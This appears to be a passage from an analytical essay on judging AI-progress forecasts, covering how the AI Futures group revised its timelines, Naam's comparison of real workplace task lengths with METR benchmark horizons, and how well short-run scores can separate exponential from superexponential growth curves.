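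The group has revised its predicted dates in both directions, which is evidence against the suspicion that it always postpones them, or always moves them earlier to raise the alarm. This doesn't show that any forecast was accurate. The later dates it gave in December 2025 came mainly from new equations, and the earlier dates it gave in 2026 came mainly from new measurements and METR's report on Anthropic. The revisions therefore partly reflect the group's repairs to its model.

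The medians also exaggerate how much some of the forecasts changed. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for AC moved about two and a half years earlier, but his 10% date stayed at around mid-2027. Someone who wanted to know whether AC might arrive by then would have seen almost no change. (The August dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which was less clear for the earlier ones.)

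Large swings in a forecast can reveal overreaction, even if they cancel out. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the sum of the squared changes in an event's probability, from the first forecast until the outcome is known, averages *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first probability. If the first probability is 30%, the total should average 0.21. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 10%, then to 50%, and then to 20% has already reached 0.29, before the final move to 0% or 100%. One such path could be bad luck, but the same pattern across many questions would suggest that the forecaster reacts too strongly to news. The AI Futures authors would need to publish probabilities for the same dated events in every update before anyone could apply this test to them.

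Frequent revision also makes it unclear which forecast to score. If graders count only the last version before an event, forecasters tend to look good because the evidence is nearly complete by then. A fairer method scores every version and weights each score by how long that version stood.

### Whether real work matches the forecasts

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that forecasters have been checking their predictions against the wrong data. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. From these data, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates made by converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, and the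 original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

Exponential growth can make up for even these large ratios fairly quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Part of the gap also comes from a difference in units. METR times skilled people who may be new to a particular problem, and a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten leaves a 3.3-fold gap, or about seven months at the same doubling rate.

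The forecasters have a partial answer on the level of ability. *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times and real working times could differ greatly, and in August 2026 the forecasters gave the most weight in their forecasts to coding uplift, which doesn't require a time horizon. But much of the evidence for uplift comes from staff estimates, which have their own problems.

Naam's claim about growth is a more serious challenge. He reports that OpenAI's real-world task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the gap would keep widening and no fixed delay would correct for it. However, four months is a short period, and usage data are biased because people hand over harder work as tools improve. The success rate on hour-long tasks can therefore stay flat while ability rises.

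OpenAI's figure offers a good test of this disagreement. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach about two hours by October 2027 if it doubles every four months, but 32 minutes if it doubles once a year. OpenAI would have to keep its method constant, since its November data already used a different method from September's. Giving each new model the same set of typical internal tasks would remove most of the bias from changes in use.

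Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October. If the economists are closer to right, the November forecasts overstate AI's contribution to the speed-up.

### Why short-run scores only partly rank long-run models

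Success on short-range questions is some evidence of skill at longer range. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports that accuracy declined faster with distance on topics where experts had no advantage at short range. Forecasters who can beat others on next year's AI results deserve somewhat more trust about the 2030s, and there is little reason to give special trust to those who can't. However, rival models may make the same predictions over the whole period for which there are scores, so the scores may not help us choose between them.

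The table compares an exponential curve, on which time horizons double every four months, with a superexponential curve, on which the first doubling also takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The final column assumes a measurement as uncertain as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

| Time from now | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth | Typical likelihood ratio for the true curve |
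|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8-fold | 10-fold | 1.1 |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 51-fold | 2.1 |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 415-fold | 56 |

The measurement is almost useless for choosing between the curves after one year. It is nearly enough to choose between them after two, but on the superexponential curve the horizon becomes infinite only 16 months later, so a company or government that waited for a clear answer would have little time left to use it. Extra measurements during the first year would help less than the same number of independent ones, because they would all use METR's tasks and share any errors in them.

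Forecasters often grade their own predictions. The AI Futures team decides which of its predictions count and how to combine them, and it deserves credit for publishing its misses. But a team has more reason to replace a poor metric after a bad result than after a good one. Outside critics also choose their evidence, and Naam's comparison depends on his adjustment to OpenAI's data.

The Olympiad bet's procedure was better in this respect because Christiano published the probabilities and his planned updates years before the result. Modellers could similarly give probabilities for a shared list of dated questions, with the metrics and their weights fixed in advance and someone else doing the scoring. Sarma and colleagues recommend that universities, governments and civil society groups build the capacity to test influential models independently of the companies whose futures those models predict.
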